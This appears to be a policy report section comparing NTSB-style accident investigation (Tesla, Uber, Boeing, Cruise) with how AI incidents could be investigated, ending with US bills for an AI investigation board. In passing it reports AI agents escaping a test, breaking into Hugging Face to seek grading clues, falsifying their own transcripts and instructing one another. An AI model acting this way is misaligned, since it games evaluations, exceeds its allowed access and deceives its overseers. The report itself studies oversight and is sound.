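Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1974. An investigator may have to criticise the department's own rules and oversight, so the public would have reason to doubt one that belonged to the department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which was part of the Department of Homeland Security, faced similar doubts over SolarWinds.

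The president nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, according to NTSB guidance (2024). No more than three may come from the same political party. By law, the president can dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown challenged his dismissal in court. The NTSB's investigations continued because the other members stayed and permanent staff do most of the work.

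Under the NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), investigators can enter the accident site, take possession of wreckage and records, question anyone with relevant knowledge, and issue subpoenas, which a federal court can enforce. Other federal agencies may run their own inquiries, but the NTSB has first access to the evidence. It alone decides when and how anyone tests that evidence or extracts data from it, so a manufacturer cannot take apart a failed component or read a flight recorder before investigators arrive. If the accident turns out to be a crime, the FBI or local police take the lead.

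The penalties for obstruction are uneven. Under the statute in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, violating any of several aviation provisions carries a penalty of at most $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for an aircraft manufacturer. But anyone who knowingly conceals part of an aircraft involved in an accident can go to prison for up to ten years. That crime covers the aircraft and the property on board, not the manufacturer's files. An AI incident leaves no wreckage, so a similar law for AI would have to cover logs and copies of the model.

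The NTSB also has more control over publication than invited investigators do. It can publish a company's trade secrets if it needs them to support a key finding, a recommendation or its conclusion about an accident's cause. The company can comment first and gets at least ten days' notice, but the NTSB makes the decision. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the final decision about which non-public information the outside investigators could publish.

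### From the accident to the final report

After a major accident, the NTSB sends a team to the site, and one of its staff, the investigator-in-charge, runs the inquiry. The team splits into groups that study particular subjects, such as the engines or the flight recorders. Roughly a month later, the NTSB publishes a preliminary report, which contains facts but no analysis, according to the NTSB's *Media Resources*. Each group then writes a longer factual report, which goes into a public file called the docket. The NTSB sometimes also holds a public hearing, where witnesses testify under oath.

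Staff analyse the evidence and draft a final report. In major cases, the NTSB's five board members debate the report at a public meeting and vote on the "probable cause", the agency's official explanation of the accident. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months for the whole investigation. The agency can issue urgent recommendations at any time before the investigation ends. By contrast, the Cyber Safety Review Board published nothing while Microsoft's customers relied for months on an explanation that the board knew was unsupported.

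The docket lets outsiders check the conclusions against much of the evidence. Nobody has yet published anything comparable for an AI incident, although Anthropic released the transcript of its most worrying break-in.

The NTSB cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days, but companies have no such duty. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using automated driving features in conditions they were not designed for. By February 2020 five had replied, but Tesla had still not done so after 881 days.

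Refusing an NTSB recommendation is sometimes reasonable. The NTSB wanted airlines to require child seats for children under two, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, replied that parents who had to buy an extra ticket might drive instead, which is more dangerous. The NTSB does not weigh costs against benefits as regulators must. Its recommendations are influential in aviation partly because the FAA can make them binding, and the United States has no regulator with similar authority over AI developers.

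### Limits on use in court

Nobody can use an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages. This stops juries from treating the NTSB's finding of probable cause as a verdict, and it gives companies less reason to fight over the wording. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the court removed both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that drew on it. Companies also cannot ask a court to overturn the probable cause, according to a federal appeals court ruling described in the law firm Kreindler's *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial*.

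The protection covers only the report containing the NTSB's own conclusions, not its investigators' factual reports (eCFR, *§ 835.2 Definitions*). Victims' lawyers can therefore use most of the facts the NTSB has gathered. Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board offers companies much broader protection. The NTSB has to get candour mainly through its legal powers and through what companies gain by taking part.

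### How the party system works

The NTSB has about 400 employees and handles around 1,200 aviation cases and 60 others a year. It could not employ specialists in every aircraft, engine and signalling system, so it borrows them from the organisations involved, which are called parties. In an airline crash, the parties typically include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right. The NTSB chooses the other parties and can remove them.

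Parties send technical staff, who join the groups and report to the NTSB's investigators. Where practicable, these staff must have had no direct involvement in the accident. Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids the company to withhold any relevant information. Lawyers and anyone representing insurers or claimants cannot serve, although a witness may bring a lawyer to an interview. If the company reviews its procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings.

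That last rule may have a gap. The company must identify any legally privileged material in its review, and the NTSB has said it is generally not interested in such material. OpenAI's security experts worked for its lawyers, so a company in OpenAI's position might argue that much of their work was privileged.

The parties help the NTSB establish the facts but take no part in its analysis. In 1998 the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, rejected a proposal to include them in the analysis, arguing that anyone left out would trust the result less (Hall (1998), in *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*). The parties check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose their own findings about the cause (NTSB, *The Party System*). Those proposals go into the public docket. OpenAI, by contrast, commented privately on the tone and emphasis of METR's drafts, and readers cannot see what it asked for.

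The main argument for the system is that the people who designed a machine know it best. The parties also learn about dangerous faults early enough to repair them. Another argument is that the parties' biases partly cancel out. If an aircraft manufacturer blames the pilot, the pilots' union has a strong reason to look for a fault in the aircraft. Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had overseen the NTSB, said in Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) that he could not recall a party being found to have withheld information.

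### RAND's criticism and the NTSB's response

In the same article, *Salon* described such a case. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, investigators wanted to know whether heat from the air-conditioning units could have created flammable vapour in the fuel tank beside them. Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies on the question, but it had done one for the military version of the aircraft. The company blamed poor communication between its divisions. It took about three years, and pressure from a senator, to get the study released.

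Hall had by then asked RAND, a research institute, to examine the party system. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the system worked well in most circumstances, but that "inherent conflicts of interest" could damage an investigation or the public's trust in it. The danger had grown with the money at stake, since companies knew that the NTSB's findings would influence the lawsuits after a crash. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, told *Salon* that company representatives prepared for litigation during investigations and delayed or shaded information "all the time".

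RAND proposed keeping the party system but adding experts from universities, government laboratories and independent firms as full members of the investigating teams. It also wanted the NTSB to train and equip its own staff better, because investigators who know less have to rely more on the companies. Cynthia Lebow, who led the study, opposed letting victims' lawyers join. She feared that they would rush to sign up clients, and pointed out that families do not have technical expertise in aircraft.

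The NTSB accepted part of this advice. It made a formal agreement with NASA and worked closely with several defence laboratories. But by 2007, the Congressional Research Service found that outside experts still mostly played a supporting role. Hall continued to defend the parties' "healthy tension". After the NTSB proposed new rules in 2014, a victims' families' group asked to join investigations to counter the impression of a conflict of interest. In its final rules, published in 2017, the NTSB denied that there was a conflict, arguing that its investigations are factual and have no legal consequences, and that its own staff do the analysis.

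This reply is only partly convincing. Keeping companies out of the analysis stops them from writing the conclusions, but the analysis still depends on what they disclose. Boeing could affect the Flight 800 inquiry simply by failing to produce a study. The NTSB can demand documents, but only if it knows or suspects they exist, and according to *Salon* it rarely used its subpoenas.

Companies can also lobby the board members who vote on an accident's cause. In 2001, an American Airlines jet crashed in New York after its tail fin broke off. Ellen Engleman Conners, a former NTSB chair, later said that both the airline and Airbus, the manufacturer, had pressured members intensely. The members changed the order of causes their staff had recommended, putting more emphasis on the aircraft's rudder controls and less on the airline's pilot training. Two members objected to the change. Conners believed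 lobbying had delayed investigations without changing their outcomes, and the majority had a technical reason for its decision. Still, the episode shows that lobbying can cast doubt even on a defensible finding.

The parties have sometimes behaved much better than critics expected, but a company may be an unreliable source of evidence even when it is the best one. Boeing found in its own tests that the 737's rudder could jam and reported this to the NTSB, which led to repairs costing well over $100 million. Earlier in the same series of investigations, however, Boeing and United Airlines had delayed telling the NTSB about another faulty rudder until they could test it.

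### Tesla's removal in 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the investigation and agreed not to publish information from it without approval, but then released crash data. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the release on Twitter, calling the NTSB "an advisory body" and arguing that Tesla had to release critical safety data immediately, according to Fortune (2018).

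On 6 April the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called Musk to explain the rules, and Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. Four days later Tesla issued another statement. Sumwalt told Musk on 11 April that the NTSB was removing Tesla, and confirmed this by letter the next day. In the letter, which the NTSB (2018) placed in the public docket, Sumwalt objected that the statement was incomplete and that it speculated about the cause.

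Tesla announced that it had withdrawn from the investigation. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that it did so to pre-empt its removal. According to Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*, Tesla argued that the party agreement harmed public safety by stopping it from releasing information about Autopilot. This argument is weakened by the rules, which let a party publish facts with the investigator-in-charge's approval.

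An early account from a company with a stake in the findings can mislead. Tesla had publicly blamed the driver. In its final report, in 2020, the NTSB found that the driver had been distracted, probably by a game on his phone, but also that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier and that Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention did not work well enough.

A company removed as a party loses its early access to the evidence, but it still has a legal duty to produce what it has. Tesla evidently decided that speaking to the public was worth more than its place in this investigation, though it remained a party to two other NTSB investigations. An AI developer might make the same choice, especially if its share price or a planned stock-market listing depended on how the public understood the incident.

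In AI, a publication ban might have prevented OpenAI's misleading statement in July about who had discovered the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI would also have needed permission to publish its detailed report in August. Such a ban makes sense only if the investigator publishes reliable facts quickly.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Five days before the Tesla crash, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Uber's computer was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The case resembles an AI incident more closely than an air crash does, because a developer was testing its own unfinished system and held the data that explained what the system had done.

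Uber supplied those data to the NTSB, which reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in a preliminary report two months later. The sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic movements, and had not designed the system to alert the operator.

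The final report, adopted in November 2019, added that the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The operator had been watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

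The NTSB needed Uber's data, and outsiders would have struggled to interpret them without Uber's engineers. But the NTSB could also examine the car and the road and draw on Volvo, which had built the car. Volvo's automatic braking was off when Uber's computer was in control. When Volvo simulated the crash with the braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations. Volvo had an interest in this result, though a different one from Uber's.

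The investigation also covered Uber's management, a subject that METR and Redwood Research had to leave out at OpenAI. The NTSB could treat the software's faults and the company's supervision as parts of the same accident.

### Boeing's missing records

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Nobody died. The NTSB recovered the plug and examined it in its laboratory. Marks on the metal and the lack of damage around certain holes showed that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing before the flight.

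Investigators traced the omission to Boeing's factory, where workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets. A photo that employees had texted each other showed the plug back in place with bolts missing, but Boeing could find no record of who had opened or closed it. In March 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that newer recordings had overwritten the security footage from that time.

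Homendy had also complained to the senators that Boeing still had not named everyone on its door team two months into the inquiry. Boeing then supplied the full list and said it had given the NTSB some of the names earlier. A subpoena might have produced the list sooner, but not a record that nobody had made. Homendy also worried that a public search for the individual workers would make others afraid to speak.

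At a briefing for journalists in June 2024, a Boeing executive disclosed non-public details of the investigation and speculated about the cause. The NTSB accused the company of having "blatantly violated" its rules, and Boeing apologised. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation, barred the company from questioning witnesses at a hearing in August, and planned to subpoena it to appear there. It also told the Justice Department about the briefing. The department was deciding whether to prosecute Boeing, having informed a court in May that the company had broken an earlier settlement.

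Unlike Tesla, Boeing remained a party. This seems better than removal when the investigator still needs the company's knowledge, because the company loses its privileges but keeps the duties it accepted as a party.

A year later, the NTSB found that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, so they did not consistently document the removal of parts. It also faulted the FAA's supervision. The NTSB therefore treated the missing record as part of the explanation. Similarly, if a developer had never recorded who approved a risky test or why, an AI investigator could treat that gap as a fault in the developer's system, even if it could not reconstruct the decision.

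### Where the comparison with AI fails

Plane crashes are rare and easy to notice, while AI agents carry out huge numbers of tasks and may do harm that nobody notices. No investigator could study every case of an agent breaking a rule. Serious cases may be few enough to investigate, however, since Anthropic's widest search of its own records found nothing as severe as the four break-ins it already knew about. The NTSB's road investigations are a better precedent here than its aviation investigations, because the agency leaves most road accidents to others and selects those with wider lessons. Rules written in advance could require developers to search their own runs, report certain events immediately and preserve the evidence until an investigator decides whether to take the case.

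Aircraft carry recorders that must survive a crash and store specified information in a form investigators can read, whereas AI developers decide what goes into their transcripts and how long to keep them. Cars fall between the two. After a fatal crash involving Autopilot in 2016, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla's own software to make the car's data readable. The NTSB later recommended that the government define the data such vehicles must record.

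Rules require aircraft to carry recorders, and those rules have needed changes. The cockpit voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines jet kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time to save the recording of the accident. The same year, Congress passed a law requiring recorders that keep 25 hours. Developers could face similar rules on what a transcript must contain and how long they must store it. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts, so developers would also need to keep the official copy where agents cannot reach it. Aviation does not need this safeguard because an aircraft cannot rewrite its own flight recorder.

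The party system may also work less well for AI. In an airline crash, several companies with opposing interests check one another's claims, but an incident inside a developer's own network may involve nobody else. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator could have appointed Hugging Face, Modal and JFrog as parties alongside OpenAI. Without other parties to check the developer's claims, the investigator would need the independent experts that RAND wanted, and would have to recruit and clear them before an incident.

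The hardest difference to overcome is scientific, because nobody can yet inspect a large language model and identify which part of its training caused reckless behavior. Engineers know how metal breaks, so the NTSB could tell from a few holes that bolts were missing. In the Tempe case, investigators could identify the design decisions that had stopped the car from braking.

The NTSB could not at first explain why a 737 crashed in Colorado Springs in 1991, and blamed the rudder only after a second crash and years of tests. In 1999 Lebow warned that faults in electronic aircraft might leave no permanent trace. Investigators can run experiments when the cause is unclear. To make this possible for AI incidents, a rule could require developers to keep a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident, with its settings, and let investigators run it.

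Anthropic used such access to test Mythos 5 and found biased reasoning in the model, but could not trace it to a single cause in training. An outside investigator with the same access might not have been able to do so either, but could have established independently how the model behaved and whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions.

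## Cruise and the withheld account of a crash

After an accident, NTSB investigators can take possession of a vehicle's data before its maker has interpreted them. But when a robotaxi injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, officials at first relied on what its developer, Cruise, chose to show and tell them. Cruise ran a driverless taxi service in the city and was about 79% owned by General Motors (GM). Its car had hit the woman and then dragged her about 20 feet. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it when the company briefed regulators that day.

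The public can compare what Cruise's employees knew with what they told officials, because the law firm Quinn Emanuel quoted their internal messages in the report on its inquiry. The firm wrote the report for Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) filed it with a California regulator.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. a human-driven Nissan hit the woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of Cruise's car, which ran her over at about 19 miles an hour. Cruise's car braked to a stop, then less than a tenth of a second later drove on with her underneath, reaching nearly 8 miles an hour. The Nissan's driver fled.

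Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car's software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. After a frontal collision the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led it to look for somewhere else to stop. The software could have kept the car moving for up to 100 feet, but it stopped sooner because it detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

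Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, so Cruise had a good defence for the collision. It had no defence for the car driving on afterwards, because Exponent thought a reasonable driver would first have checked what had happened.

### What Cruise knew by morning

Cruise had some of the evidence within an hour. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Remote operators in Arizona had been connected to the car, and one later described hearing bumps, but Cruise did not interview them until the following week. The best video available that night lasted 14 seconds and ended before the dragging.

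Early news reports blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan. Managers spent much of the night trying to correct this, and at 12:53 a.m. the company issued a statement about the Nissan. Its press team also prepared a line for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The team apparently believed this at the time.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, an engineering director, wrote in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the woman had been underneath, and Wood replied, "I believe so". The channel had 77 members at the time. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting that covered the dragging. The full video, 45 seconds long and from nine cameras, had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28.

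Senior leaders met at 6:45 and considered correcting the press statement, but they left it unchanged, partly because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. Into the afternoon, the press team kept showing reporters a video that ended as the car reached the woman and telling them that the car had stopped at once. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published this claim. Senior members of the press team knew by then that it was false, but none of the later penalties was for misleading the press.

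### What each official saw

Cruise planned to play the full video for officials and wait for questions. Wood played it from his home computer, which had a poor internet connection.

| Time on 3 October | Audience | Video | Discussion of the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with interruptions | None |
| 10:30 a.m. | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | Cut out before the car moved again; Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. | None |
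| 11:30 a.m. | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol | Disputed | None |
| About 12:30 p.m. | California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi services | None; Cruise says it offered | None |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, several times | Only after officials asked |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had prepared an answer in case anyone asked. During the meeting the video kept freezing, and Wood paused it to take questions and never resumed. Another Cruise lawyer wrote afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected questions once NHTSA had the complete copy.

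At 2:37 p.m. Cruise filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of such a crash. The form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left out the dragging. The report was drafted by a paralegal who said he had not known about the dragging, and approved by the deputy general counsel, who had. Cruise also omitted it from its ten-day report and first included it on 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account.

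Accounts differ on how much of the video the DMV saw. Its officials were sure that the footage had ended when the car first stopped. Most of Cruise's participants in the meeting remembered playing the full video with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not settle the matter. Cruise also did not file the DMV's collision report form, which asks for a description of the accident. It believed that the form applied only to cars with a testing permit, and this car had a permit for commercial service. The DMV therefore had to rely on the meeting and a short email that left out the dragging.

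Shortly after that meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved" (quoted in Luu's detailed notes on the inquiry). Neither the deputy general counsel nor the colleague corrected the regulators' misunderstanding.

The connection held at the 3:30 p.m. meeting, and city officials soon asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise's staff confirmed that it had. Two of them were seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared watching the car start moving again to a "jolt of lightning". The dragging was therefore obvious to anyone who saw the whole video clearly, which NHTSA and probably the DMV had not done.

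### How the omission came out

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says the department learned of the second movement only from another government agency. Bloomberg News identified that agency as NHTSA, which had noticed the dragging only when it watched the copy of the video Cruise had sent. Cruise had failed to tell the DMV about the dragging.

On 10 October the DMV asked for the full recording from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a different, nine-minute video from six cameras, without the lower front views that showed the dragging most clearly. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day. At a tense meeting on 16 October, a highway patrol official told Cruise it had an "affirmative duty" to give officials information even if they did not ask for it.

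The dragging would almost certainly have become public even if NHTSA had never spoken to the DMV. On 6 October, four days before the DMV requested the recording, Forbes reported the dragging, citing the president of the city's Board of Supervisors. City police and firefighters had seen the full video, and the CPUC had already demanded footage, which it received on 19 October. On the first morning, a Cruise engineer had warned colleagues that outsiders could discover the dragging by comparing Cruise's video with a social media clip that showed where the car ended up.

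It is much less certain that anyone outside Cruise would have learned how much its staff knew when they briefed officials. The evidence was in company messages, which came out through an inquiry that Cruise commissioned only because the DMV had acted. Even the basic facts of an AI incident inside a private network might stay hidden, because no firefighters or passers-by with phones would be there to witness it.

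### The suspension and the commissioned inquiry

On 24 October 2023, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. It said it suspended the commercial permit because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information. The suspensions carried no fine, but they were the most damaging sanction. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and Fortune (2024) reported that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees. The DMV could act before proving anything in court because Cruise needed its permission to operate, whereas AI developers need no such permit to run their internal tests.

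Cruise's executives hoped that an outside inquiry would prove the DMV wrong. According to Luu's notes, chief legal officer Jeff Bleich wrote on the day of the suspension that people would not trust the word of Cruise's employees, and he suggested hiring an outside firm. The head of government affairs agreed, adding that proving the DMV's claim false would be "important reputation saving". Cruise retained Quinn Emanuel the next day.

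The firm had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and records. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It did not interview any of the officials Cruise had briefed, and some contractors refused to speak to it after losing their jobs. The firm's remit did not include the safety of Cruise's cars.

GM was also the firm's client. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported none of GM's. The firm did mention that GM urged Cruise to make its third report to NHTSA more complete, which reflects well on GM. Readers cannot tell whether GM's other conversations about the crash were equally creditable.

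Cruise released the findings in January 2024, although the report was marked as legally privileged. A CPUC judge had ordered the company to file a copy by the end of the month, which limited its freedom to keep the findings private. On the day of the release, Cruise also disclosed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive.

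### The fines

The CPUC received the full video 16 days after the briefings. It accused Cruise of giving it incomplete information and of misleading the public about their dealings with each other. A CPUC analyst swore that Cruise had not offered to show the video on 3 October. The Cruise employee who had phoned the analyst remembered making the offer, and a colleague's note from 10 October supports his account. Cruise proposed to pay $75,000 but eventually paid the maximum of $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) breaks down as $7,500 for each of 15 days. The commission did not resolve every dispute about what had happened, and SFist (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation.

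NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024. In its *Consent Order*, NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed its first two reports on the crash. The settlement also put the company under at least two years of oversight, with reports every 90 days on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. Cruise had by then reviewed its past reports and added missing details to those on four earlier crashes, all of them minor.

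The criminal case ended in November 2024. Prosecutors had charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise accepted responsibility and paid a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if the company complied with a three-year agreement, which included a safety compliance programme.

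The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing its inquiry, sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available. Such credit gives companies a reason to investigate themselves thoroughly, though Cruise offered to cooperate only after learning that the government had opened an investigation. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which draws on the company's own publications, may discourage thorough internal investigations.

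The three fines totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman about $8 million, according to SFist. For a company backed by GM, the fines were a weak deterrent compared with the loss of its permits.

### Bad judgement or deception

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It said the evidence it had seen did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and openly discussed the dragging with city officials that afternoon, which people trying to hide the dragging from another regulator would be unlikely to do.

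This is persuasive evidence against a plan to conceal the dragging from every regulator. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that some employees realised officials had missed the dragging and were content not to tell them. Witnesses told Quinn Emanuel that one participant in the DMV meeting said afterwards, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". The firm replied that relief after a meeting does not prove that anyone went into it intending to deceive. That is true, but Cruise then had another ten days to tell the DMV before handing over the video.

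The officials' findings conflict with Quinn Emanuel's less than they might seem to. The DMV's rule on misrepresentation does not mention intent, and NHTSA asserted only that Cruise had known the facts it left out. The DMV and NHTSA could both be right even if nobody at Cruise had planned to deceive them.

The criminal charge is harder to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's account, because it required intent. It concerned the written report to NHTSA, which the firm had attributed to an uninformed paralegal and careless supervision by lawyers. Cruise admitted the charge in a settlement, so no court tested the evidence, and the prosecutors' announcement does not identify whose intent was at issue. To avoid a trial, a company may also admit more than prosecutors could have proved. On the other hand, a finding of incompetence was better for Quinn Emanuel's clients than a finding of deceit, and the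 prosecutors could question witnesses themselves.

The deputy general counsel had identified the second movement as the main issue that morning, but hours later she approved a written report that left it out. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the omission was simply an oversight. Some Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel they had understood the form to cover only the collision itself, which would make the omission a legal error. The firm rejected that reading and concluded that Cruise's lawyers had misunderstood what NHTSA required. Readers can question the firm's judgement because it published the messages it relied on. They can't do the same with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, which quotes no OpenAI employees.

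## US proposals for an investigation board and for company-hired auditors

No American agency has the job of finding out why an AI agent broke into another company's systems. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed two boards that might do it, along with several bills on incident reporting and audits. The Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments, under which AI companies hire their own auditors.

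### Senator Markey's board

Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed the Medicare breach. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the public was learning the details "piecemeal" from companies with "little incentive to disclose their failures".

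Markey's board would closely resemble the NTSB. The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts, and could subpoena witnesses. The Cyber Safety Review Board, by contrast, had only part-time members and could not compel anyone to cooperate.

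The new board would mainly review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also review near misses, meaning unauthorised hacks that were "narrowly averted", and systemic weaknesses in the AI supply chain. Its remit would include gaps in federal oversight, so it could criticise the government as well as developers.

The board would work separately from regulators and law enforcers, and could not assign legal fault or liability. But this ban would limit only what the board writes. To make witnesses candid, a law would also have to restrict how anyone else could use their testimony. The failed 2023 bill for the Cyber Safety Review Board would have done this for voluntary answers. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to OpenAI's lawyers while California is suing the company.

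Mark Warner, another Democratic senator, had proposed an AI Risk Board in July, but it would deal with testing models before release, not with incidents. Its members would include people chosen by the heads of CISA, the National Security Agency and the Treasury, along with outside experts, some of whom would work with AI developers (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). Those experts would be useful on a testing board, but on an investigation board they would bring back the problem of competitors judging one another, which Microsoft complained about in 2024.

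### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the bill

The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified for a review under Markey's bill. Because Hugging Face is a private company, the incident would probably have had to count as an attack on critical infrastructure. Federal law generally reserves that term for systems so vital that their loss would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health. A lawyer could argue that Hugging Face meets this definition because many developers depend on it, but the agents opened five datasets and copied four code repositories, which is far from a national emergency.

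The supply-chain provision fits the attack better. Hugging Face distributes models and datasets that other companies build into their products, so a break-in there is a good example of a weakness in the AI supply chain. The near-miss provision fits less well because nobody averted the attack.

Other incidents of 2026 would qualify less easily. The Medicare portal belongs to a foreign government, and the organisations that Claude broke into in Anthropic's tests do not appear to have been federal agencies or operators of critical infrastructure. The design is weak because its main criterion is who the victim was. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it held clues about how their test was graded. If they had expected those clues to be on a federal server, the same failures inside OpenAI would clearly have fallen within the board's remit.

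OpenAI would have had no say in who investigated. President Trump would have nominated the five members, at least two of them from outside his party. That is a clear improvement on an inquiry whose members, dates and questions the developer approves. But the board would have depended on the president, who dismissed an NTSB member in 2025 and whose administration removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Five-year terms protect members only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissing them.

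Subpoena power would have been most useful for questioning the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that a suspicious run could continue. No outside investigator is known to have questioned them. It would have been less useful for examining the research prototype behind most of the attack, which OpenAI deactivated afterwards, because a subpoena might cover the model's files but not the means of running them. A law could solve this by requiring the developer to restart the model under secure conditions and let the board's staff test it.

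### Keeping the model for investigators

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill that followed the attack, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records for investigators, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Those records would include the model's weights and its telemetry, the data a system collects about its own operation. This matters because a subpoena for the prototype would be useless if OpenAI had deleted it. The bill would also let regulators slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat.

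The bill's triggers fit the Hugging Face attack better than Markey's do. Politico's list of them, which the Office of Rep. Lieu reposted, includes at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, a model's attempt to hide its capabilities or evade a shutdown order, and other losses of control. The attack almost certainly counts as a loss of control, because hundreds of agents had escaped their test and were taking instructions from one another. It killed nobody and probably did much less than $100 million in damage.

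Developers might dislike these duties, since they would have to store a dangerous model securely for as long as investigators needed it. But causes would be harder to find without the model, because Anthropic made its most useful discoveries about its own break-ins by running the models again. Preserving the weights does not by itself give an independent investigator the right to use them, so the Kill Switch Act would work best alongside a board like Markey's.

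### The bipartisan review board

A second proposal for a board, a bipartisan bill, came in mid-November. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that the bill followed a series of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

Outages and escaped agents need somewhat different rules. Customers notice an outage at once and can describe the damage, but none of the first three organisations that Claude broke into had noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them. A review board that could act only after a visible disruption would miss such cases. If it also lacked subpoena power, developers could refuse to cooperate, as some companies did with the Cyber Safety Review Board.

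### The White House Accord and its auditors

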